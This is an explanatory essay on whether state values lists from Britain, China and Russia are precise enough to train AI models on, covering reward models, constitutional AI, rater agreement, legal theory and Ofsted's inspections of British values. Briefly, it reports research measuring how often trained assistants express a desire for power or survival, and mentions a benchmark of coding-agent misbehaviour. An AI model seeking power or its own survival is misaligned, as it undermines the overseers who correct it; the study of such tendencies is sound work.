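# Can a state write down national values precisely enough to train an AI on them?

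## What would a list of national values need in order to train an AI?

An official values list is a short set of values that a state has named as the nation's own in a law, decree or policy. Schools in England must promote four "fundamental British values": democracy, individual liberty, the rule of law, and a fourth that combines mutual respect with tolerance of different faiths and beliefs. The Chinese Communist Party adopted twelve "core socialist values" in 2012, some for the nation (prosperity), some for society (equality) and some for the individual (patriotism). A Russian presidential decree of 2022 sets out "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", a longer list that includes patriotism and the strong family.

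Governments drew up these lists for schools, officials and citizens. Some now expect AI models to respect them too. Russia's AI law of 2026, for instance, cites the values in the decree. A developer who has to comply needs a specification, a text about how a model should behave that the developer can use to train or judge the model. Whether a values list can serve as a specification depends partly on its wording and partly on when in training the developer uses it.

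### How developers train a language model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The developer feeds the model very large amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts it to better predict the next word or piece of a word. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small research model on 500 billion of these words and word pieces. A model picks up most of its knowledge and abilities at this stage, along with whatever attitudes run through the text. By the end, it can continue a document but is not yet a good assistant.

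Post-training makes it one. The usual sequence, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, begins with fine-tuning on examples: the developer collects good answers to sample requests and trains the model to imitate them. Then come ratings. The model writes several answers to the same question, and raters pick the one they prefer. From these choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The scores have a definite meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

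P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that leads by two points should win about 88% of the time. The developer tunes the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices, then optimises the assistant so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model is only a proxy for what the developer really wants, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length guide, points out, and the data behind it are noisy.

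### Where a list could enter

The earliest stage at which a state could introduce its values is data selection, which means choosing, filtering or reweighting the texts on which the model trains. For one version of their model, Minder and colleagues used a classifier to grade every document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and excluded anything graded 3 or above, about 5.5% of the text. A ministry could commission a similar classifier for disrespect towards the family, for example, though somebody would first have to decide which documents count as disrespectful. The team also tried adding short first-person comments to about a tenth of the documents. A model that had been given a written set of principles wrote these comments.

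A list could also serve as instructions to human raters. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters usually get little guidance beyond being asked which answer is better. It quotes Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as having largely let its raters use their own intuitions about "helpfulness" and "harmlessness". A list of values would narrow the raters' task, but they would still have to use judgment. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats each rating as a small act of interpretation, in which the rater has to work out what the user is asking, decide which principles bear on it, and settle any clash between them before choosing an answer.

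Human ratings are expensive, and an AI constitution can replace many of them. The term means a written set of principles that a developer uses in post-training to rate or revise a model's answers. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, set out the steps roughly as follows:

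1. The developer prompts a helpful model with requests that may draw harmful answers.
2. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of one principle, drawn at random from the constitution, and the model rewrites the answer. This repeats several times, with a fresh principle each time.
3. The developer fine-tunes a new model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a model judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a randomly drawn principle.
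5. The developer optimises the new model on those verdicts, as with human ratings.

A model judge is a language model that scores another model's answers against a text. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant in which the judge receives the question, one principle, and two answers marked A and B. The researchers record the probability the judge gives to each letter and train the reward model on those probabilities. Nobody has to read the answers, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the assistant may inherit the judge's biases.

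National values would fit into this procedure without changing it. One principle in Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude already calls for the response that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", wording that could serve as a national motto.

A state might prefer to leave training to the developer and test the finished model before release. A regulator would ask the model questions and have people or another model compare the answers with the list of values.

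### A vague text can still train a model

This training method still works when the text is vague. Kundu and colleagues tried a constitution with essentially one idea, "do what's best for humanity", and trained a large assistant on the judge's verdicts. Human raters found it almost as harmless as an assistant trained on principles about specific harms, and its responses expressed a desire for power or survival less often. Detailed principles still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

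This is a point in favour of short official lists. If "what's best for humanity" is enough to train on, then democracy and the rule of law ought to be enough too. But raters, judges and training data settle whatever the text leaves open. A judge asked which of two answers is better for humanity will always return a probability, and the reward model learns from it whether or not the text supports the choice. Kundu and colleagues count this as a significant drawback of a very short constitution, which "offloads important normative questions to an opaque AI model". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model will fill in a general principle from the perspectives best represented in its training data, and that the slant may be hard to see before release. In a study by He and colleagues, five model judges all leaned towards broad readings of their rules, but by different amounts. The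 researchers suggest that the same constitution could produce noticeably different assistants depending on the underlying model.

A company may be able to accept that. It is more awkward for a state, which presumably writes down national values so that the nation's understanding of them prevails over the one a model absorbs from another country's web pages. "Precisely enough" therefore has to mean that the text itself decides most cases, not just that training on it produces a polite assistant.

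### Four requirements

For an official values list to work as a specification in this sense, four things should hold:

1. Competent readers label the same answers the same way.
2. The text contains some rule for cases where values conflict.
3. The text matches what the state and its people mean.
4. Someone can check the result.

**Agreement between readers** is the easiest of these to measure, though raw percentages mislead. Suppose two raters each go through 100 answers and mark whether each one respects a value. They agree on 80, which sounds good. But if each of them passes half the answers, two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Kappa is a measure of agreement that takes out this share:

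kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement.

If each rater instead passes 90 of the 100 answers, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 80 agreements yield a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, violations were so rare that a few disagreements about them lowered kappa to around zero despite high raw agreement. A test of national values could easily have the same problem, because most chatbot requests don't conflict with any national value. It is therefore worth reporting both raw agreement and kappa.

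Raters can agree fairly well when they know exactly what to look for. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where each rater checked answers for one named violation, people agreed with each other on 88.9% of labels (kappa 0.76) and with a model judge on 86.7% (kappa 0.71). Raters agree less on abstract questions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and concluded that 79% never define what they mean by values. Even with their own rubric, the researchers agreed on whether a paper defined value 75.1% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.22.

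The closest thing to a test of a national list is a study by He and colleagues, which gave five model judges 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution and a sample of real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half the conversations, and for a rule about "universal equality, recognition, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination" this happened in more than 85% of them. Requiring all five judges to agree is a strict standard, and the judges may have disagreed partly about whether the rule applied to an everyday chat. Still, the Chinese list also includes equality, as a single word with less detail than this rule.

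People do not necessarily apply a written definition more consistently than models do. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a test in which three people and three models used the same detailed definition of nonviolent crime. The people disagreed among themselves on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, and the models on 84. But agreement among models is weak evidence of what people would say, so this result alone does not justify a state letting models do the reading. For an astronomy labelling exercise, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.60 between two leading models and 0.17 between people.

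**Conflict** arises even among values that everybody endorses individually. When a user requests jokes about a religion, an English rater has to weigh individual liberty against respect for different faiths, and the list does not rank them. To estimate how often principles conflict, Buyl and colleagues had a model decide which answer each of 21 principles favoured in two public datasets of paired answers. Principles favoured opposite answers in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that had a preference favoured the same answer, or none had a preference, which leaves the rater with no guidance. They argue that adding principles reduces this indifference but probably produces more conflict.

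Long specifications have the same problem. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, examined OpenAI's detailed public specification, the Model Spec. When a user asks for risky information that might have a legitimate research use, refusing breaches the instruction to "assume best intentions" and helping breaches the safety rules. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think the problem is using bare text to represent values at all. If a student asks a "helpful" assistant for the answers to a take-home exam, for example, giving the answers, refusing, and explaining the concepts could all count as helpful. They think law works better because it comes with precedent and procedures for interpretation. However, a rule for conflicts can be quite simple. Buyl and colleagues mention that the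 European Union treats the ban on torture as absolute, while freedom of expression may have to give way to public safety. The Swiss AI Charter, which accompanies the model in *Apertus* (2025), has an article on conflicts between values.

**Matching what is meant** is a separate requirement from agreement. Raters would agree perfectly (a kappa of 1) on a rule that counted an answer as patriotic whenever it named the country, but the rule would be useless. In a subtler case, He and colleagues had a model reword rules so that different styles of interpretation would give the same verdict. The model changed "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty to "not promote or condone" them, and the disagreement score fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Yet a neutral description of torture passes the new rule and arguably fails the old one. Most of the people who checked the rewording saw no substantial shift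 in meaning, but He and colleagues caution that consistency does not guarantee that a rule matches what its maker intended.

The state may also have meant to be vague. Loose wording helps legislators who disagree to vote for the same text, as He and colleagues point out, and agencies and courts can work out the details later. Training has no equivalent of those courts. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) uses Denmark as its example of a country writing an AI constitution for its own model. It proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and printing minority wordings beside the main one where good-faith disagreement persists. This seems more honest than claiming a consensus that does not exist. But it leaves the model's behaviour on contested provisions to whoever trains and deploys the model, so the specification is still incomplete.

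**Checking the result** is simple if the test has an answer key. Minder and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions in which only one of four options complied with their constitution. But real users want open-ended answers, which need a judge, and judges may disagree. Zhang and colleagues gave three model judges the complete Model Spec and 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models. Any two judges agreed on 68–77% of the answers, and a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.42. One judge flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic, while the other two flagged 35.5% and 36.5%. The questions were designed to force hard trade-offs, so the figures for everyday questions would probably be better. But the Model Spec is far more detailed than any official values list, and the failure rate could still change by more than ten percentage points depending on the judge.

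## What do official lists of values say, and what do they leave undecided?

Britain's official list has four values, China's has twelve and Russia's has seventeen, if each paired entry, such as historical memory and the continuity of generations, counts as one. Governments' reasons for writing these lists explain much of what the lists leave out.

### Britain: an entry in a glossary

The British wording comes from the Home Office's *Prevent Strategy* (2011). Prevent is a programme to stop people becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism, and ministers wanted a test for which organisations they would refuse to fund or work with. The document's glossary therefore defines extremism as "vocal or active opposition to fundamental British values", including the four that schools in England now promote.

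The same glossary defines "ideology", "resilience" and "radicalising locations", but it doesn't define the values, give examples of them or rank them. The word "including" suggests that there are others. Theresa May, then Home Secretary, gives a list in her foreword that has only democracy in common with this one: universal human rights, equality before the law, democracy, and full participation in society.

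Officials in the Home Office's counter-terrorism unit wrote the strategy, with independent oversight from Lord Carlile, a lawyer and peer. Their three-month consultation drew more than 400 responses to an online questionnaire and about 600 people to 11 events. But the questions were about Prevent, and according to an article in The Conversation, neither parliament nor the wider public discussed the values themselves. According to the glossary, its definitions "are not always authoritative in any wider context". Even so, in 2014 Michael Gove, the education secretary, made schools promote the values, and inspectors began checking that they did.

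The Home Office wrote of tolerance of different faiths and beliefs, but the wording changed slightly in the version for schools, which Mogra's *Fundamental British Values* gives as tolerance of "those with different faiths and beliefs". Tolerating a believer is less demanding than tolerating the belief, and a rater grading a joke about a religion might well decide differently under the two versions. Mogra also refers to four values in one place and five in another, presumably because mutual respect and tolerance can count as one value or two.

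Earlier governments had not settled what British values were either. Mogra recounts that Tony Blair named fighting poverty and securing justice among them in 1997, and fair play, creativity and tolerance in 2000.

In 2024 the government replaced its definition of extremism. The new one, as quoted in the NSPCC's *Radicalisation* (2024), concerns ideologies "based on violence, hatred or intolerance" with certain aims, such as destroying other people's fundamental rights. Gove, by then communities secretary, announced the change and called the 2011 definition "insufficiently precise", according to the Politics.co.uk guide *What is extremism?*. The government therefore no longer uses the values to define extremism, which was the Home Office's purpose in writing them down, but schools still have to promote them.

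### China: twelve words and a great many instructions

China's list has a much grander origin. The Party leader Hu Jintao announced the twelve values in his report to the 2012 Party congress, *Firmly March on the Path of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*. Such reports are arguably the most authoritative documents in the Chinese system. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Core Socialist Values* traces the project to 2006 and describes it as a response to a sense of social crisis, as growing wealth brought corruption.

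In December 2013 the Party's General Office followed with a long set of instructions, available in English as DigiChina's *Opinions Concerning Fostering and Practicing the Socialist Core Value View* (2013). They divide the values into three groups: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are goals for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law are for society; and patriotism, dedication, good faith and amity are what individuals should show. The stated purposes include building a consensus on values and consolidating the guiding position of Marxism.

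Most of the document is about putting the values into textbooks, legislation, village rules, news reports and online culture. It calls for a mechanism to catch policies that deviate from the values, but the passage doesn't explain how to recognise a deviation. The three groups of values are not ranked, so they don't help an official who has to choose between harmony and freedom.

In his speech at Peking University, *Cultivate and Practice the Core Socialist Values*, Xi Jinping (2014) gave the official account of how the Party chose the values. He told students that agreement came after "sorting out opinions and understandings from all walks of life", but he did not mention who had taken part or what they had disagreed about. Yet he gave the values a demanding role, calling a nation's core values its standard for judging right and wrong.

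Explanations of the values exist outside the list. Under the 2013 instructions, scholars are asked to interpret them. *社会主义核心价值观* ("Core Socialist Values"), a booklet compiled by Chongqing University's Party propaganda department (2014), has separate essays on prosperity, democracy, freedom and others. In *The Core Socialist Values of the Chinese Dream*, Gow (2017) worked out what each value means from leaders' speeches, Party theory and several hundred propaganda posters. He concluded that the Party and Western liberals mean markedly different things by words like freedom and democracy. A developer who trained a model on the twelve words alone, with an American model as judge, could easily end up with a model that uses the liberal meanings.

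Translation adds a smaller difficulty. Each value is a single two-character word in Chinese, but the official English version of Xi's speech uses "prosperity", "civility" and "dedication" where DigiChina's translator chose "wealth, strength", "civilization" and "respect for work". An answer about table manners has more to do with "civility" than with "civilization".

### Russia: a longer list and a public row

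The Russian list is part of a security policy. Presidential Decree 809 of November 2022 implements part of the 2021 National Security Strategy, which makes protecting traditional values a national priority. Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security* (2026) argues that the underlying doctrine goes back to the Kremlin's alarm at the Moscow protests of 2011.

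Three of the seventeen values could appear in a human rights charter: life, dignity, and human rights and freedoms. Others concern the country (patriotism, citizenship, service to the Fatherland, the unity of Russia's peoples) or personal conduct (high moral ideals, mercy, a strong family). The rest are creative work, humanism, justice, collectivism, mutual help and respect, historical memory and the continuity of generations, and the priority of the spiritual over the material.

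Russia's list caused more public argument than Britain's or China's. The Culture Ministry published a draft on 24 January 2022. The state's Likhachev Heritage Institute had put it forward, according to a Russian article, *Традиционные ценности и книжная культура* (2022) ("Traditional Values and Book Culture"). Theatre directors, including the head of the Bolshoi, objected in an open letter. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Theater Execs Protest Ministry's Traditional Values Push* (2022), they complained that much of the text repeated earlier decrees, and the chairman of their union called the project censorship. Conservatives were unhappy too. ADC Memorial's *The dictate of "traditional values" faced unexpected opposition* (2022) reports that the Safe Internet League wanted the text to give the traditional family priority in raising children.

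More than 100,000 votes on the government's website supported the draft and almost 80,000 opposed it, but the site let people vote as many times as they liked. These figures come from CNE.news' *Protecting traditional values only on the basis of religion, Russian church says*, which also describes the Orthodox Church's main objection. Metropolitan Hilarion, a senior cleric, asked why the list left out faith in God, and the drafters replied that mentioning it would "divide society". The ministry suspended the discussion on 14 February.

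The final decree keeps the draft's list of values, which omits faith in God. A new paragraph credits Christianity, Islam, Buddhism, Judaism and other religions with shaping values common to believers and non-believers, and gives Orthodoxy a special role. The Moscow Times' *Russia Vows to Defend Traditional Values Against US and Gay Propaganda* (2022) reported that the Church welcomed the decree.

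The Russian text gives an interpreter more guidance. MEMRI, an American institute that translates foreign media and documents, published a draft in English. The draft defines traditional values as "moral guidelines" that pass from one generation to the next and underlie Russian identity, which describes the values as a group without defining any of them. But it also describes a "destructive ideology" opposed to the values, with examples such as the cult of selfishness and the denial of Russia's positive contribution to world history. And it specifies that protecting the family includes protecting marriage as a union of a man and a woman. A rater could apply that provision quite consistently, but would find it much harder to do so with "high moral ideals".

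### Why vague wording wins assent

The dispute over God illustrates what the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. His 1995 article of that name describes how people who disagree about fundamentals can still agree on something by leaving out part of the reasoning. Sometimes they accept a general principle and leave its applications open, as the makers of constitutions often do. For example, people can all endorse freedom of speech while disagreeing about whether it covers pornography or election spending. In Russia, an Orthodox priest and an atheist officer can both support mercy and the strong family, as long as the decree doesn't insist on a particular source for these values.

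The Conversation observes that the British list's broad wording lets many people sign up to it and avoids definitions that might cause controversy. This is useful if the state wants a statement that most of the country can accept. But each clarification gives somebody a reason to withdraw support, so fewer people may agree with a list that is precise enough to train an AI.

Sunstein was more interested in the opposite kind of agreement, where people agree on a particular case but not on the theory behind it. Two judges may both rule for a tenant, one because she values fairness and the other because he values efficiency. This is closer to what training needs, because a reward model learns from raters' verdicts on answers, without the theory behind them. A state could perhaps get its raters to agree on many individual answers even if they would never agree on a definition of liberty.

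For some values, though, a longer definition would only move the argument to the wording of the definition. In a 1956 paper, the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term "essentially contested concepts" for concepts whose users endlessly dispute their proper use. People use such a concept to praise an achievement that has several parts, and they can reasonably weigh those parts differently. Democracy was one of Gallie's examples. It may mean chiefly that a majority can choose and remove the government, that every citizen has an equal chance to reach office, or that citizens take an active part in political life at every level. A person can put any one of these first without misunderstanding the word.

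A government can still decide what a word on its list means, as the Chinese Communist Party does when it tells citizens what socialist democracy is. A fixed definition is enough to label examples consistently, but it does not persuade people who meant something else by the word, and the word may have been put on the list partly because of them.

Even uncontroversial words don't clearly cover every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example was a rule against taking vehicles into a park, which clearly covers a car but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Whoever wrote the rule probably wanted quiet and safety, and never considered whether the children's fun would justify a little noise. Hart argued that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are unsettled as well as their words,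 and someone has to decide when a case like the toy car comes up.

Hart also thought that most cases are plain. If a user asks for help stuffing ballot boxes in a council election, any competent rater using the British list will fail an answer that provides it. So an official list does decide some answers. The difficult cases are the political and religious questions whose answers a state is most likely to care about.

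### A preacher, a mosque and two raters

Suppose a council votes to ban street preaching near a mosque, and a user asks a model whether that was right. The model answers that the ban was wrong, because people may preach in a public street and the police can deal with anyone who harasses worshippers. Two raters have to mark whether this answer respects fundamental British values.

The first passes it. It defends the preacher's individual liberty and asks the neighbourhood to tolerate a different faith. The second fails it. Elected councillors made the decision, which is how democracy works, and the answer shows little respect for people who want to pray without a stranger outside telling them their religion is false. Both have read the list carefully. In fact, each of them could have cited all four values:

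| Value | Against the ban | For the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Free argument in public is a condition of democracy | Elected councillors voted for it |
| Rule of law | Officials need a clear legal basis for limiting speech | A properly made order is law, and people should obey it |
| Individual liberty | The preacher's freedom to speak | The worshippers' freedom to practise their religion undisturbed |
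| Mutual respect and tolerance | Tolerance of the preacher's beliefs | Respect for the worshippers' beliefs |

If the model had defended the ban instead, the raters would have swapped labels. On a test made up of such pairs of answers, each rater would pass half the answers and they would never agree. Kappa would be (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1, the lowest possible score.

The model could also present both sides and decline to choose. The raters might then agree to pass the answer, and a developer may well prefer it. But neutrality on disputed questions is itself a policy, and none of the four values requires it. A strict reader could object that a model isn't promoting liberty if it declines to defend it.

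The obvious remedy is to rank the values. Without ties, four values can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and the twelve Chinese values in 479,001,600, but neither list gives a ranking. The Russian decree includes the priority of the spiritual over the material as one entry in its list, but does not rank the other entries. Singapore's official list is unusual in placing the nation before the community.

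Although the number of possible orders is large, a committee could rank twelve values in a few days by answering 66 questions of the form "does this one come before that one?" A ranking alone would not settle the mosque case, because both raters can appeal to whichever value is at the top. Suppose the committee also fixed the meanings of the four values, so that liberty counts against the ban and the other three count for it. If the highest-ranked value always decides, the ban is wrong under the 6 orders that put liberty first and right under the other 18.

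Ranking values in a strict order is also a crude way to settle conflicts between them. If democracy always outranks liberty, a minor by-law passed by a close vote outweighs even a severe loss of freedom. Richardson (2015) argues in *British values and British identity* that none of the British values is absolute and that each needs another to balance it, as the rule of law needs justice. Balancing depends on how much of each value is at stake, so a state would also have to address amounts and circumstances. None of the three lists does this, though fuller texts might.

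### Law also runs on vague standards

Lawyers may find this unremarkable. English law tells people to take "reasonable care", and businesses, drivers and doctors manage to work under that requirement. *Rules versus Standards*, a 1992 article by the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow, gives a widely used explanation. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, gets most of its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, gets its content afterwards, when a court decides whether a particular driver went too fast.

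Rules cost more to write, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to use, since everyone who needs to know what the law requires has to work it out or pay for advice. If a rule costs F more to write and saves c each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of applications n is large enough:

n > F / c

A hypothetical rule that costs £500,000 extra to write and saves £50 per decision pays for itself after 10,000 decisions. A popular chatbot could answer that many questions in minutes, so detailed rules seem worthwhile where enough of the questions are alike. Kaplow notes that accidents are common but any particular combination of circumstances is rare, so writing a rule for each one would be wasteful. Questions to a chatbot are probably at least as varied. His analysis therefore supports precise rules for things users ask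 about constantly, and standards for the rest.

A vague standard gradually acquires rules as courts decide cases and later courts follow those decisions. In *Redmond-Bate v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1999), for example, police had told three women to stop preaching on the steps of Wakefield Cathedral as a crowd turned hostile, and arrested them when they refused. The High Court quashed one woman's conviction. It held that the officer had no good reason to expect her to cause violence, and that any threat came from the hecklers. It also held that free speech includes irritating or provocative speech, so long as it does not tend to provoke violence.

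That case does not settle whether a council may ban preaching near a mosque, but a rater who knew it could ask a better question than which value sounds more important. The council must also follow a procedure. Under a 2014 act, English councils can issue orders prohibiting activities that harm the quality of life in a public place, but they must have particular regard to freedom of expression. People who live in the area or regularly visit it have six weeks to challenge an order in the High Court.

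This seems to me the strongest reply to the complaint that the lists are vague.

Constitutions are full of words like liberty and equality, and countries with working courts govern themselves by those words. Richardson similarly concedes that the unclear terms in the British Home Office's wording hardly mattered, because courts would interpret them if anyone brought a challenge. But he thinks teachers need more clarity, since their careers may depend on it.

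### What would do the court's job for a model?

Training gives a standard its content unusually early. The model has to have some disposition towards street preaching before the first user asks about it, so the standard has effectively been turned into something more like a rule. A group of raters or a model judge usually makes this change, and the legislature and the courts do not.

Raters decide many cases without building up precedent, because nobody has to follow the reasons behind an earlier label and usually nobody records them. They also have no equivalent of the third judge who breaks a tie when two others on a panel disagree. If half the raters prefer the answer that criticises the ban and half prefer the one that defends it, the reward model fits their choices best by giving the two answers equal scores. Training then provides no signal on the disputed point, and the assistant's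 answer depends on what it absorbed in pretraining or on incidental features such as tone.

Ordinary courts could hear some disputes, for example when a regulator rejects a model and the developer appeals. But they would be slow, and a user who gets a slanted answer about a mosque has little reason to sue. A government body could act faster. The Russian draft that MEMRI translated proposed an inter-agency body with the power to examine documents, events and other materials for compliance with traditional values. Such a body could rule consistently, but it would belong to the same executive that wrote the list, so a developer who thought a ruling misread the decree would need somewhere else to appeal.

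A closer equivalent would be an independent panel that reviewed disputed answers, heard both sides, and published its decisions with reasons. At 20 answers a working day, it would produce about 5,000 rulings a year. The developer could train on these rulings and give them to the model judge alongside the list, and parliament could overrule any it disliked. The panel would have to choose its cases well, because a ruling on preaching outside a mosque is only useful if the model applies it sensibly to a protest outside a clinic.

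## What happened when England inspected schools for British values?

Since 2014, inspectors from Ofsted, the national schools inspectorate, have had to judge whether schools in England promote the four fundamental British values. A bad verdict can put a school into "special measures". In some ways the inspectors' job is easier than rating a chatbot's answers, because they are trained, usually spend a day or two on site, and can ask follow-up questions. A short list of values should therefore work as a standard here if it works anywhere.

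### The Birmingham letter

In November 2013 the leader of Birmingham City Council received an anonymous document about "Trojan Horse", a supposed plot by Muslim school governors to replace head teachers with others who would run the schools on more Islamic lines. Newspapers reported the story in March 2014. Richardson calls the document an incompetent forgery and points out, for instance, that it named the council's own director of children's services as the chief plotter, a detail the newspapers left out.

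At least five official bodies investigated anyway, according to *Counter-extremism policy in English schools* (Long, 2016), a briefing for MPs. Michael Gove, the education secretary, also appointed Peter Clarke, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, to review the evidence. Clarke did not look for terrorism, radicalisation or violent extremism, and he found none. But using the Prevent strategy's definition of extremism, he found "clear evidence" that people with influence in the schools espoused extremist views, sympathised with them or failed to challenge them.

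The House of Commons Education Committee came to almost the opposite conclusion in March 2015. It said that, apart from one incident, none of the inquiries had found evidence of extremism or radicalisation in any of the schools, and that the affair was mostly about bad governance. The government replied that the committee was downplaying what had happened to the children.

All three had much the same evidence, but they seem to have disagreed largely about what counts as extremism. The Prevent definition covers "vocal or active opposition" to the values. A governor who fails to challenge someone else's opinion is neither vocal nor active, so Clarke was reading the definition broadly (he also relied on a speech by David Cameron about a "spectrum" of extremism). The committee apparently used something closer to the everyday meaning. The choice affected individuals. In September 2015 the education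 secretary barred Tahir Alam, who had chaired the trust running three of the schools, from managing independent schools or serving as a governor of a council-run school.

### From respecting the values to promoting them

The government had already changed the rules by then. Private schools, and state schools outside council control such as academies, previously had to encourage pupils to respect the four values. From 29 September 2014 they had to "actively promote" them. Council-run schools have an older duty to promote pupils' moral and cultural development, and the Department for Education advised them that this now included promoting the values. Guidance followed in November. According to a later edition of *Counter-extremism policy in English schools* (Long, 2018), every school now needed a clear strategy for "embedding" the values and had to show that its work with pupils was effective.

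Other official texts use different verbs again. The professional standards for teachers, as Revell and Bryan (2018), in *Fundamental British Values in Education*, explain, tell them not to "undermine" the values. Inspectors currently work from Ofsted's *State-funded school inspection toolkit* (2026), which is about pupils' understanding and respect. The four values have hardly changed since 2011, but what people have to do about them has changed a good deal:

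| Text | Who it concerns | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' Standards, 2012 | Teachers | Not undermining the values |
| School regulations until September 2014 | Private schools and academies | Encouraging pupils to respect them |
| School regulations from September 2014 | Private schools and academies | Actively promoting them |
| Ofsted handbook, 2015 | Pupils | "Acceptance and engagement" |
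| Ofsted toolkit, 2026 | Pupils | Understanding and respect |

These are different tests. A school that promotes tolerance to teenagers who reject it might satisfy the 2014 regulations but not the 2015 handbook. A pupil can explain how Parliament works and still think the country would be better off without it.

A chatbot's neutral answer about the preacher near the mosque would meet the standard for teachers, who must not undermine British values, but not the one for schools, which must actively promote them. As well as listing the values, the state would have to decide which of these standards the chatbot should meet.

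### The first inspections

In September 2014 Ofsted announced surprise two-day inspections of about 40 schools. It reported on 35 of them in November. Inspectors had concerns about the curriculum in 17, and judged that 11 of those were not preparing pupils for life in Britain. Some of the 11 taught too little about other faiths, and some did not develop pupils' tolerance of communities unlike their own.

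Eleven out of 35 is 31%, but this is weak evidence about English schools in general. Ofsted chose many of the schools because it already had worries about them, such as falling standards or a narrow curriculum. Revell and Bryan think the inspections mattered more as a signal to every school, Christian or Muslim, to take the values seriously.

Inspectors had little guidance. According to The Conversation's *Debate over national values is a threat to the education system*, their 2014 handbook mentioned values four times, most specifically in relation to pupils' social development. One early result was the report on St Benedict's, a Catholic secondary school in Bury St Edmunds. Inspectors wrote that younger pupils "show less awareness of the dangers of extremism and radicalisation" and questioned whether the school prepared pupils for modern Britain. Ofsted withdrew the report very soon after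 publishing it, apparently because of concerns about its quality, but people had already read it on the school's website.

An inspector could easily end up writing that sentence, because nobody can observe tolerance in a couple of days, but an inspector can ask a class of eleven-year-olds what radicalisation is. Yet awareness of radicalisation isn't one of the four values, and a child who has never heard the word may be tolerant. The inspectors seem to have judged something they could check instead of what they were supposed to judge. Ofsted's withdrawal removed a doubtful verdict, but other inspectors couldn't learn from it what the right verdict would have been.

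That autumn Ofsted also downgraded Sir John Cass, a state school in east London, from the highest grade, "outstanding", to the lowest, "inadequate". Inspectors objected to the separation of boys and girls in parts of the school and to weak guidance about extremist material online. The school may have got worse since its previous inspection, but inspectors were probably also looking for different things. Schools of several religions complained about inspectors' questions. In March 2015 Sean Harford, Ofsted's national director for schools, told a conference of head teachers that inspecting British values had "made life difficult" for the inspectorate, although he considered it among its most important work.

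### How consistent were the inspectors?

The Education Committee noted in 2015 that people were questioning the "reliability and robustness" of Ofsted's judgements, and told Ofsted to restore confidence. The obvious check is to send two inspectors to the same school separately and compare their conclusions about British values. Ofsted does not seem to have published such a test.

Ofsted has published a study of whether inspectors agree on overall verdicts. In 2017, pairs of inspectors independently carried out short inspections of 24 schools already rated "good", and agreed on the outcome in 22 (92%). This is a good result, even allowing for chance. If each inspector had confirmed the school's grade 80% of the time, for example, they would have agreed in 68% of schools by chance, and kappa would be about 0.74. But an inspector deciding whether a school is still good can use test results and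 a previous report, and has no equivalent evidence when judging mutual respect.

A larger study, *Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?* (Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims, 2023), found that a school's verdict depended partly on who inspected it. It analysed more than 30,000 inspections in England between 2011 and 2019. Ofsted's permanent staff gave harsher verdicts than its freelance inspectors, and men were slightly more lenient than women towards primary schools. These verdicts were again overall grades. Verdicts on the values were probably no more consistent, since inspectors had much less to work with.

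### What schools produced as evidence

Schools needed evidence that they promoted values like democracy. The department's 2014 guidance suggested activities such as mock elections and school councils. Schools wrote policies, put up displays, held assemblies and marked on their lesson plans which value each topic covered. A market in teaching materials also developed. Revell and Bryan found no textbooks on fundamental British values when they searched online two years before their book came out, but found a rapidly growing number by the time they finished it.

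One popular resource was a set of slides for a "British Values Week", in which Tuesday was Rule of Law Day. Pupils had to give the age of criminal responsibility and say where serious offences like murder are tried. Later slides asked them to think about the case of Alexander Blackman, a Royal Marine sentenced to life imprisonment for shooting an injured Taliban fighter. Revell and Bryan credit the teacher with raising a hard case, but note that nothing earlier in the slides had prepared pupils to discuss what makes a law just.

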